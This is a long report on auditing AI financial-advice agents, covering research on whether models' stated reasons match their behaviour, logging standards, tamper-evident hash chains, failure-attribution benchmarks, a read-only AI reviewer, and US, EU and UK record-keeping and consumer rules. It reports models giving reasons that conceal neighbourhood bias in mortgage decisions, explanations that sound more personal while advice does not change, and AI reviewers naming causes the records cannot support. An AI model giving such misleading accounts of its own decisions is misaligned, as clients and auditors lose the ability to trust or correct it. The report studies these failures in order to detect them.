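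AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance workers' licences. They asked each model whether a given input, such as a company's profit, would raise the predicted probability, lower it or make no difference. They then varied the inputs and measured how the predictions changed. The models' answers matched the measured effects 25% to 57% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, while random guessing would have matched 33%. The answers were about each input's effect in general, not in a particular decision, so the test shows how poorly the models described their own general behaviour.

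A mortgage experiment came closer to explaining individual decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real American applications. Both versions had the same applicant finances, but the original used figures for the actual neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and the altered one used figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level. For applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

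The models had to pick their reasons from the nine standard codes that American lenders report, such as credit history and debt relative to income. None of the codes mentions the neighbourhood, although a model could choose "other". So a reader of the stated reasons would not learn that the neighbourhood had changed the outcome. The fixed list partly explains this, but even when a model rejected both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area. This was true even of Mistral-7B, whose rejection rates barely differed between the two versions, so an audit of its decisions alone would have missed the problem.

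An inaccurate explanation for refusing credit can break the law. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the US rule that a lender's reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored".

An agent's explanations can improve without its advice improving. When Ross and Lo required GPT-5.4 Nano to search the web before recommending a portfolio, two AI judges found the new explanations more relevant to the client in 87% of comparisons. But different clients' portfolios became more alike, with average overlap rising from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have concluded that the advice had become more personal.

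*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on average, a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and 15% of those from small ones, misled every model that used them to make a prediction. Stated reasons are therefore worth keeping as leads for an investigator, provided the firm labels them as the model's account. The firm can check a stated reason by changing the fact the model cites and seeing whether the answer changes.

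### What standard traces leave out

Many firms will base their records on an existing standard such as OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does in timed entries called spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature and the data source. Recording both models is useful because a provider may map a general model name to a particular version.

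However, the instructions and messages are optional, so a firm that keeps the default settings may not record their exact words. The conventions also lack fields for the date an input was valid or the intent behind an order, as Ren and colleagues point out. A firm would have to add its own field for the tax years the allowance page applies to. The conventions are still in development, so field names may change.

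Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how much such gaps matter. They built 216 simulated runs in which one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record and a later component acted on it. In a third of these runs, the reference was out of date, like the old allowance page. They added 96 runs without faults and asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether each run had failed and where the fault began.

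With the full record, the models found the exact step where the error began in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. With only the basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, they still detected nearly every failure but found that step at most 0.5% of the time. Almost all their answers pointed instead to the step where the damage appeared, which in the pension case would be like blaming the calculator for the £2,000.

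The missing information was mainly which reference the agent had selected. When Zhu and Pu removed only the entries that showed this, no model found the origin of any error. A record that is good enough for detecting an error may therefore be useless for finding its cause. OpenTelemetry may still allow diagnosis, because Zhu and Pu kept only its generic fields and a firm can add more.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

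Even a complete record is weak evidence if the firm could have edited it after a complaint. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which a hash function *H* computes each record's short code from the record itself and the code before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

In a toy version, the code starts at 0. For each record, we multiply the previous code by 3, add the figure in the record, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose someone later changes the limit to £60,000 and the answer to £22,000, so that the agent appears to have been right.

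| Record | Original figure | Original code | Altered figure | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contributions | 38,000 | 73 | 38,000 | 73 |
| 2. Limit | 40,000 | 61 | 60,000 | 79 |
| 3. Answer | 2,000 | 49 | 22,000 | 24 |

If the forger leaves the old codes in place, a check fails at record 2, because the altered figure produces the code 79 and the stored code is 61. If the forger recalculates every code, the chain is consistent again but ends in 24 instead of 49, so anyone who kept the original final code can tell that something has changed.

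The toy function is easy to cheat, since a limit of £40,097 would also give 61. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same code. A firm can remove private data without breaking the chain. In the system *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the software clears the encrypted contents of an old record but keeps the record's place in the chain.

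The final code has to be stored where the firm can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several options, including a trusted timestamping service and a public blockchain, and notes that if the operator alone runs the log, others still have to trust the operator. Even with outside storage, a firm that deposits its final code once a day could rewrite that day's entries before the deposit.

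### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the firm puts into it, true or false. If the agent's software records that an adviser approved an answer when nobody did, the chain will preserve the false entry. Checking the chain's codes also won't reveal a conversation that the software never recorded.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log outside that software flagged all 28. The paper also points out that one authentic entry can prove that an agent made a statement, but a missing entry cannot prove that it didn't. If a client complains that the agent told them to pay in £34,000, the firm needs independent records that would have captured the statement to support a denial.

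*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes one source of independent records, which is a receipt signed by the service that receives an agent's request, stating what the service observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a log that outside witnesses also sign. In the pension case, the provider's system could sign a receipt for the agent's request and the two payments it returned. If the agent's log later omitted the £12,000, the receipt would still show it.

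Such a receipt would not show whether the model took the £12,000 into account, and the provider could sign a wrong figure. It also provides little independent confirmation if the same firm runs both the agent and the database. Figuera describes the protocol and measures the speed of its cryptography, but does not show that the protocol works in an advice firm.

Clients could hold receipts as well. The aiAuthZ system issues a QR code containing a hash of the content and a tag made with a secret key. In tests, 94% of the codes remained readable after people forwarded, compressed or cropped the image. A client could keep a screenshot of the advice for the firm to verify. But the same secret key makes and checks the tag, so an ombudsman would have to rely on whoever held the key. A public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the signer can make, would be better evidence in a dispute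 with the firm.

### How hard it is to find the faulty step

Someone still has to interpret a full and authentic record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on general research questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

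The best method for identifying the agent named the right one in 53.5% of runs. A different method was best for identifying the step, and it found the decisive one in 14.2%. GPT-4o named the agent more accurately when it read the whole log at once, but found the step more accurately when it read one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would find the right agent 20.6% of the time and the right step 11.6% of the time, so the best result for steps was barely better than chance.

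Later results are somewhat better. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step reading found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs. It came within three steps about 60% of the time, but that is a wide margin because many of the runs have no more than ten steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model that beat larger general models. A method can also name the right agent by luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on the harder runs GPT-4o identified the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time.

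An advice agent that works alone may be easier to diagnose. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 runs that succeeded until researchers planted an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs because methods already score close to the maximum on them. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can give away the answer, so high scores may partly reflect how researchers planted the errors.

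Zhu and Pu's results also suggest that natural failures are much harder to trace. On 218 real failed runs from another benchmark, the five models found the decisive step only 10% to 24% of the time, even with nearly complete records. The pension answer involved three tool calls, each of which an engineer could check in minutes, but a long conversation between several agents would be harder to check.

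### An AI reviewer that cannot change the records

No firm could have people examine every answer this closely, so Ren and colleagues propose an AI reviewer with a narrow job. Ordinary software keeps the records, runs the replays and compares the agent's figures with outside sources. The AI reviewer reads this material, picks out suspicious cases, reconstructs the order of events and drafts findings. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, then decides whether to accept them.

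The reviewer has read-only access, so it can't alter the records or the agent it examines. It has to cite the records behind every finding and state how strong each record is. For a finding about the £2,000 answer, it would cite the library entry for P12 and the calculator's log, and the auditor would open those instead of trusting the summary. Ren and colleagues also want the reviewer to use a different family of models from the agent, so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors. This should help, although in Ding's tests models from two companies often chose the same wrong answer.

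They have not built or tested the design, and existing models are prone to naming a cause when the record does not establish one. Zhu and Pu gave their five models pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible records, so the only correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. When the records were detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first cut the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. A firm testing an AI reviewer should include cases where the record is not enough to identify the cause.

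A firm should not use an AI reviewer where a simple rule will do. Once the library records which tax years each page covers, ordinary software can flag every answer that applied the wrong year's limit. An AI reviewer would be more useful for reading years of meeting notes to find clients who mentioned buying a flat before the agent told them to put their money where they couldn't easily withdraw it.

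## Record-keeping rules in the United States and the European Union

An auditor can trace an error only through records the firm has kept, and the law partly determines what it keeps. Firms in the United States and the European Union have to apply general rules written for letters, emails and phone calls, because neither jurisdiction has a rule that lists what to record when an AI agent gives investment advice. The general rules clearly cover communications between the firm and the client, but it is much less clear whether they cover the agent's prompts, searches and reasoning.

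### What FINRA suggests

On 9 December 2025, FINRA published its oversight report for 2026, its first annual oversight report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA treats hallucinations as a risk to accuracy. It warns that a misread rule or wrong client data can affect decisions, and that outdated training data can distort a model's output.

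FINRA suggests testing a model's accuracy and reliability, then monitoring its prompts and responses once it is in use. Monitoring may include logging prompts, outputs and model versions, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. Regular checks involve less human review than having a person approve every answer. FINRA also says that agents may exceed the user's authority or lack the specialist knowledge for a task, and that their many steps make results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but it doesn't specify what a log should contain.

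FINRA's guidance on monitoring agents is not binding. It describes steps that firms "may want to consider", and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 FINRA post about agents, states that it creates no new requirements. A broker that stores no prompt logs has therefore not broken a rule merely by ignoring the suggestion, but it could still have broken one of the general rules on supervision or records, which apply whatever technology the firm uses.

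FINRA released its next report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA now warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors and that "limited auditability" may make the risks worse. It suggests safeguards that include keeping detailed activity logs, giving someone clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. UBS's agents can carry out trades once an adviser approves them, which would not fit the last suggestion.

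Banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2, guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong or that staff misuse them. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it sets no standard for what a bank's advice agent should log. The securities rules still apply to the bank's brokerage arm.

### The binding American rules

As of August 2026, neither FINRA nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had set retention requirements specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers on a panel covered in the article said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The main duties depend on whether the firm acts as a broker, which carries out trades and may recommend them,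 or as an investment adviser, which charges for advice.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What the firm must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Brokers | Communications about the firm's business | Three years |
| Records under Regulation Best Interest | Brokers with retail customers | Information collected from and given to the customer | Six years |
| Advisers Act Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers | Written communications about recommendations and advice | Five years from the end of the financial year |
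| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers | Evidence that someone reviewed communications | As for the communications |

A broker that advises a client on 10 December 2026 must keep the exchange until December 2029, and the client information it collected that day until December 2032. An investment adviser whose financial year ends in December must keep the same exchange until the end of 2031. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the main American trade association for brokers and investment banks, points out that many firms are both brokers and investment advisers. They can't practically separate the two kinds of communication, so they tend to keep everything for the longer period.

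Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for the firm's business. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. Merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. The firm's records must also show who prepared an outgoing letter or email. If an agent drafted it, the name of the adviser who sent it is not a complete record, so it would be sensible to record the agent's version as well.

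Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as a retail communication, and that firms must review and retain both. It is a retail communication if the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and correspondence if it sends it to 25 or fewer. A reply about one client's savings would normally be correspondence, but a standard answer given to everyone who asks about a fund could be a retail communication, which a senior person generally has to approve before the firm sends it.

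Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security, so it covers unsuitable advice as well as false statements. But the SEC chose not to require brokers to write down the basis for each recommendation, although it encouraged them to do so for some. A broker could keep every required record of a conversation and still have nothing that explains why the agent recommended a particular fund.

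### Write-once storage or an audit trail

Rule 17a-4 also governs how brokers store the records it covers. For many years they had to use write-once storage, which nobody can alter or erase until the retention period ends. In 2021 the SEC proposed an alternative, which Sidley's *SEC Announces Long-Awaited Updates to Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021) describes, and it adopted the final rule in October 2022. The alternative lets staff change a stored record, but the system has to keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, so that the firm can recreate the original.

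If an employee tried to change a stored answer from "a fund of shares" to "a savings account" after a complaint, write-once storage would block the change. A system with an audit trail would allow it but keep the earlier wording, the time of the change and the employee's name. Either approach makes the record tamper-evident, but neither can show that the first entry was true. The software that rewrote the logs in the IBM study and lost some of the tools' outputs would have met neither standard.

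Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to protect electronic records reasonably against loss, alteration and destruction, but it doesn't prescribe either kind of storage. Rule 17a-4's storage standard applies only to records that brokers must keep, so a broker that decides its prompts are not records may store them however it likes.

Leaving the records with the company that supplies the AI model is also a problem, because a third party that stores a broker's records must give the SEC an undertaking to hand them over on request. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse to do so, partly because they designed their services so that they can't read their customers' files. A broker should find out whether its supplier will give the undertaking before relying on the supplier's log of conversations.

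### The dispute over prompts and responses

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications that relate to their "business as such". The records it covers include bank statements, originals of communications and descriptions of transactions (SEC, 2025). The SEC has never precisely defined "communications" or "business as such", and lawyers disagree about whether these terms cover an employee's exchange with an AI tool.

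Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives arguments for and against retention. One argument against it is that people communicate with other people but give commands to software, so a prompt resembles a database search or a spreadsheet formula, neither of which a broker would normally keep as a communication. Another is that a prompt may concern something other than the securities business, such as the wording of an internal procedure. Finally, the rule's phrase "inter-office memoranda and communications" might be a complete list of the internal messages that firms must keep.

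The last of these arguments is weak, because in the rule the phrase follows "including", which usually introduces examples. The second is also weaker than it was. In February 2026, in *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, the firm argued unsuccessfully in an Illinois federal court that "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that some of its text messages did not relate to its securities business. In any case, a question about which fund to recommend to a client is plainly part of a broker's business. For an advice agent, the main dispute is whether a message between a person and a program counts as a communication.

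Diamond and Sheridan cite FINRA's advertising FAQ, in which FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. FINRA also expects firms to keep chatbot messages that investors can see. This guidance nearly settles whether firms must keep an agent's messages to clients, but it leaves open whether an adviser's private prompt is a record.

A second argument is that a prompt to a commercial model goes to an outside company whose employees may read it, so the prompt is an indirect communication with those employees. Under this argument, the duty would depend on where the model runs. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers would send nothing to anyone outside, even if its staff typed the same words.

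The argument from the rule's purpose is stronger, because prompts and responses can show what a firm knew, how carefully it worked and whether it took shortcuts. In a hypothetical from Diamond and Sheridan, a compliance officer has ChatGPT write a supervisory procedure, the firm adopts it, and FINRA finds that it lacks key elements. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether the officer asked for those elements and the model left them out, or the officer never thought of them.

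According to Smarsh's *FINRA Updates*, FINRA had asked the SEC which AI outputs count as records, but no formal guidance had followed. Until guidance is issued, FINRA expects firms to decide for themselves and to put their policy in writing. Smarsh sells archiving software, so it benefits if firms decide to keep more. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious brokers to restrict staff to approved tools that save both prompts and outputs.

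SIFMA takes the opposite position. In its October 2025 letter, it asked the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from" AI tools from the retention rules, arguing that they are not communications between natural persons or messages to and from customers. This reasoning fits an adviser who uses an AI tool to prepare for a meeting, but not an agent that writes to clients, because its outputs are messages to customers.

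The rule that SIFMA drafted for brokers would have the same effect. It covers customers' communications only with people who must register with the broker's regulator. An AI agent is not a registered person, so a broker might no longer have to keep a recommendation that an agent sent directly to a client, although it would have to keep the same recommendation from an adviser. SIFMA says that firms' supervisory duties would not change and that firms could keep more records than the rule requires. Even so, the client would depend on the firm choosing to keep the recommendation, which is the most important piece of evidence.

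Rule 204-2 now covers advice "given or proposed to be given", but SIFMA's draft for investment advisers would cover only advice given. If an agent wrote an unsuitable recommendation and an adviser rejected it, the firm would have less reason to keep the recommendation, even though it could reveal a fault in the agent that other advisers might miss.

The SEC has begun to reconsider both rules. Its July 2026 agenda lists a proposal to clarify "business as such" in Rule 17a-4 and another to amend Rule 204-2. The second would address the scope and burden of keeping electronic communications and take account of newer technology, according to Securities Law Blog's *The SEC’S 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agenda gave October 2026 as the expected date for both, but Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026) notes that most practitioners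 put little weight on such dates. The industry has complained mainly about text messages, so the changes might clarify the rules for those but not for AI prompts.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known American cases about missing records concern employees who discussed business on personal phones and unapproved messaging apps. By SIFMA's count, the SEC brought more than 90 such cases and imposed over $2.2 billion in penalties. SIFMA objects that the SEC gave no credit for good-faith efforts to comply, and two SEC commissioners have also criticised the cases. The cases show that a firm can pay a large penalty for missing messages even if nobody proves that a client lost money.

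Most cases about AI have not concerned record-keeping. In March 2024, for example, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. PYMNTS reports that regulators have begun to bring AI cases under existing rules, so firms shouldn't expect regulators to issue a new AI rule before bringing a case.

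Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that don't treat AI exchanges as records. But they warn that a later administration could take a different view. A new president will take office in January 2029, and the SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still bring a case in 2031 over records that a firm failed to keep in December 2026.

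### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may pose a risk and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't specify whether a bank's log must include the full prompt or the retrieved text.

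Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system. A bank that builds its own agent on a commercial model may well be the agent's provider, while a bank that buys a finished agent is usually just a deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

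The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list, so the logging duties would not apply to an agent that recommended a fund to a client, but they could apply if the same app also scored her for a mortgage.

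The duties do not yet apply, even to credit and insurance. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A six-month log would also be of limited use for investment advice. A client who puts money into an unsuitable fund in December may not learn of the problem until she needs the money the following summer. By then, a firm that kept its log only for the minimum period would have deleted it.

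### Suitability and records under MiFID II

MiFID II, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, and a detailed regulation under it already govern investment advice in the EU. Before a firm recommends an investment, it must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. Where relevant, it must also ask how long the client wants to hold the investment, which may depend on plans such as buying a flat next summer.

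The regulation expressly covers automated advice. A firm that gives advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability, so it can't defend an unsuitable recommendation by arguing that the model produced it.

For a retail client, the firm must also provide a written suitability report before the transaction. The report outlines the advice and explains how it fits the client's goals and circumstances, including how long she wants to invest. The American rules for brokers differ considerably on this point. An accurate report for the client with the flat would have to include that she needs the money in about seven months, and a reviewer could see at once that a fund of shares was a poor match.

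But the agent may also write the suitability report, and Ross and Lo's test showed that explanations can improve without the advice improving. A report that the agent wrote is therefore evidence of what the firm told the client, but only weak evidence of how the agent reached its recommendation.

MiFID II requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages that relate to client orders or are intended to lead to them, even if no order follows. Firms must keep these recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The American rules on communications mostly concern written messages, so a voice agent that recommends a fund over the phone could leave a fuller record in the European Union than in the United States.

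Firms must store their records so that the regulator can reconstruct each key stage of a transaction, see any correction alongside the original entry, and trust that nobody has altered the records in any other way. This requirement is close to the American audit-trail option, but it refers to transactions, so it is less useful for advice that the client didn't follow.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, applied these duties to AI in a public statement in May 2024. It expects firms to keep records of how they use AI in investment services, covering decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and later changes. It also holds a firm's management responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement covers tools such as ChatGPT that staff use without approval. Under ESMA's earlier guidelines on suitability,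 firms should also keep records in a way that helps detect failures such as mis-selling.

ESMA goes further than FINRA by describing broad categories of AI records that firms should keep. But one of these categories, "decision-making processes", could mean either a general description of how the agent works or the steps behind every answer. A firm that documented the agent's design but kept no traces could argue that it met the requirement under the first reading, even though it would be unable to explain a disputed answer.

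### One conversation under both sets of rules

Neither the US nor the EU rules cover the British pension question, so suppose instead that a client writes to a firm's agent, "I have 22,000 in savings. Should I put it into one of your funds?" The amount is in dollars in the United States and euros in the EU. The agent looks up her file, which mentions the flat, retrieves a fund's fact sheet and recommends a fund of shares.

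| Item | American broker | EU investment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Client's message | Must keep, three years | Must keep, five years, if the exchange is meant to lead to an order |
| Agent's answer | Must keep, three years | As for the message, plus the suitability report |
| Full prompt, with the firm's instructions | Unclear | No express rule, but ESMA expects records of AI systems and changes to them |
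| Retrieved text | No express rule for the copy the model received | No express rule, but ESMA expects records of data sources |
| Tool calls | Unclear, unless a call places an order | Needed if they form a key stage of a transaction |
| Model's reasoning | No express rule | No express rule, but ESMA expects records of decision-making |

The client's message and the agent's answer are the easiest items. An American investment adviser must keep both for five years. SIFMA, the main opponent, has proposed excluding the agent's answer from the brokers' rule.

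The prompt is harder to classify because it combines the client's own words, which the firm must keep anyway, with the firm's instructions, the earlier conversation and material the software has added. If the firm instructed the agent to favour its own funds, those instructions would be important evidence of a conflict of interest. But an American firm could plausibly argue that they are software settings and not a communication.

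If an adviser used the agent to prepare a reply to a client, the client's email and the adviser's reply are records, but the adviser's question to the agent and the agent's draft fall within the dispute that Diamond and Sheridan describe. If the draft warned that the client would soon need her money and the adviser deleted the warning, a firm that kept only the emails would have no trace of it.

Regulation Best Interest requires an American broker to keep for six years the information it collects from a client under the rule, so the original record of her plan to buy a flat should survive if the firm collected it that way. Nothing expressly requires the broker to record whether the agent read a copy of it. The log entry for the lookup would show this, and investigators could use it to tell whether the fault lay in the search or in how the model used the result.

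The closer a tool call is to a trade, the more clearly the rules cover it. If the agent places an order, both the United States and the European Union require the firm to keep a record of it. A call to a calculator that projects the fund's growth is less clearly covered, although a wrong projection may have persuaded the client to invest.

No rule in either jurisdiction explicitly mentions the model's written reasoning. Some providers return only a summary of it, so the firm may be unable to keep the full text. The reasoning is also the least reliable of the six items, because a stated reason may not be the actual cause of an answer. A firm that kept the reasoning but discarded the tool calls would lose the more reliable record.

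### The case for keeping everything and the case against it

Firms have reason to keep every trace because they can't know in advance which answer a client will dispute or which entry will explain it. In Zhu and Pu's tests, losing just one kind of entry hid where every error began. A full log can also protect the firm. If a client claims the agent ignored her plan to buy a flat, the firm may be able to show from the log that she never mentioned it.

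Privacy is one of the main objections to record-keeping rules. People tell a financial adviser about illness, debts and divorces, and a single tool call may copy a client's whole file into the log. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) describes a letter in which two associations of American fund managers and investment advisers warn the SEC that retention rules may harm retail investors if they increase the amount of data exposed to theft or misuse. The letter concerns electronic communications generally, but the warning applies even more to agents, whose logs can repeat the same personal details at every step.

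The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits firms to the personal data they need and forbids them to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Clients generally have a right to a copy of their data, which may include parts of an agent's log. They can also ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse where the law requires it to keep the data. A firm therefore has strong grounds for refusing to delete a MiFID II record, but weaker grounds for keeping a trace of the model's reasoning that no rule mentions, and it would need to explain why it still needs that trace.

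Cost is the industry's most frequent complaint. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*, SIFMA sent the SEC survey data showing that the rules impose enormous costs and produce far more data than regulators need. SIFMA's members pay those costs and the penalties, so they have an interest in narrower rules. Storage is probably a small part of the expense. If the full trace of an answer takes 200 kilobytes, a million answers a year would take 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Searching, securing and reviewing that material would cost much more.

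The third objection is that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain whatever records a firm has kept. In February 2026, a federal court in New York found in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege did not protect documents a person had produced with a generative AI system, even though the person later gave them to a lawyer. Diamond and Sheridan infer that people at the AI company must be able to see such exchanges. Whether or not that follows, an employee who asks a chatbot about a client's complaint shouldn't assume that the exchange will stay private. A long log also gives an opponent more material to quote out of context, such as a recommendation that the model evaluated and rejected.

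This is a reason for staff to be careful about what they write, but a poor reason not to log the advice itself. The client may have a screenshot of the answer, and without a log the firm would have nothing to compare it with.

A firm can avoid much of the conflict by setting separate retention periods for different parts of the log. It can keep the conversation, the client facts behind it, the model version and the tool calls for the full legal period. It can store each version of a retrieved document once and put only a reference in each log entry. One stored copy of the old pension page would have been enough for all 90 answers. The model's reasoning contains personal data and proves little, so the firm could delete it after a few months unless someone has questioned the answer.

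A firm has to stop routine deletion as soon as it can expect a dispute. American federal courts can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for litigation, if the loss harms the other side and the information cannot be replaced. The firm's deletion software therefore needs a way to preserve every record linked to a client from the day she complains, including records the firm had no duty to create.

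## UK rules on firms' AI tools, general chatbots and complaints

In the UK, a client's protection against a wrong answer depends largely on who gave it. Suppose the pension client asks her advice firm's app how much more she can pay in, while a friend with identical contributions asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Both systems have the figures for both payments, but they leave out the employer's £12,000 and answer £34,000 instead of £22,000. Each woman pays in £34,000 and faces a £4,800 tax charge.

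The client can complain to her firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms free of charge. Her friend can't use the ombudsman, because the FCA has not authorised the company behind the chatbot as a financial firm.

| Protection | Authorised firm's app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of service | Consumer Duty, plus suitability rules for recommendations | General consumer and negligence law |
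| Personal accountability | Senior managers answer to the FCA | None under financial rules |
| Records | Firm must keep records of its business and advice | No duty under financial rules |
| Complaints | Firm, then ombudsman | Provider, then the courts |
| If the business fails | A compensation scheme may pay | No access to that scheme |

### What an authorised firm owes its client

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers make properly informed decisions. The Duty covers information as well as advice, so the firm can't defend the £34,000 answer by arguing that it only gave her a figure.

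One wrong answer doesn't necessarily breach the Duty, which requires only what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm. A firm that had tested its agent on employer contributions and corrected the faults it found would be in a much better position than one that had never tested for them. But a client may still deserve compensation for an error that the FCA would not punish.

Firms also have to check what happens to their customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) describes an FCA review from July, which allows small firms to use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they find and address harm. Customer satisfaction would be a poor indicator for an advice agent, because a client who is wrongly told that she can pay in £34,000 will probably be satisfied until she gets the tax bill.

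Under the Senior Managers Regime, named people are responsible for parts of a firm's business. The FCA can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking a rule in their area. The manager does not normally compensate the client, but being personally accountable to the regulator gives them a reason to ask for error rates before an agent goes live and to keep evidence of the decision.

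The UK record-keeping rules depend on what the agent did. All authorised firms must keep orderly records that let the FCA check whether they followed its rules. If the agent recommends a payment into a personal pension, the firm must also keep its suitability records for at least five years. Like the American and European rules, the UK rules do not list the prompts, retrieved pages or tool calls that a firm should save.

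### What is missing with a general chatbot

A licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out. Without the insurance, a small firm might be unable to pay for a large mistake. The friend who used the chatbot has neither protection under financial rules, although general law may give her a claim.

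The outcome of a court claim would be uncertain. The UK's Law Commission found in 2025 that consumer protection law applies whatever technology a business uses, but that its effectiveness can depend on the context. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care over the answer. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case that established liability for careless statements, a bank was not liable because it had given its information "without responsibility". A chatbot's provider could rely on a similar disclaimer, although modern law limits unfair ones.

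The friend may have enough evidence, since her chat history could contain the question, both payments and the wrong answer. Her main problem may be that she would have to pay court fees, and possibly pursue a company based abroad, over a loss of a few thousand pounds.

### What consumers believe about their protection

Many consumers don't know about this difference. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

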